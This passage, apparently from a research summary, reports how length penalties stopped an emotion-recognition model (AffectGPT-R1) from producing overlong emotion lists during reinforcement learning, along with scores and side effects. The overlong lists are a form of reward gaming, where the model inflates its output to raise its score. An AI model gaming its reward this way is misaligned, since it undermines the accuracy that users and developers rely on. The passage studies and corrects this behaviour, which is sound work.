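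All three versions of the penalty stopped the overlong lists. The model scored 68.39 without a penalty and between 67.60 and 68.05 with one. Ordinary training on the same data had reached only 62.84, so most of the improvement from reinforcement learning did not depend on long lists. The choice of penalty made little difference to the score, with averages of 67.74, 68.05 and 68.00 over three runs each. However, the team says the strictest penalty made the reward deteriorate during training.

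Lian, Zhang and colleagues explain in *AffectGPT-R1* (2026), an earlier version of the work, that they had removed the KL penalty because it held back performance. They don't report whether keeping it would have limited the lists. Even with the length penalty, the finished model tended to name subtle emotions where "positive" or "negative" would have been enough. It also scored 0.2 to 1.9 points lower than its predecessor on four sentiment tests with sound, video and text as input.
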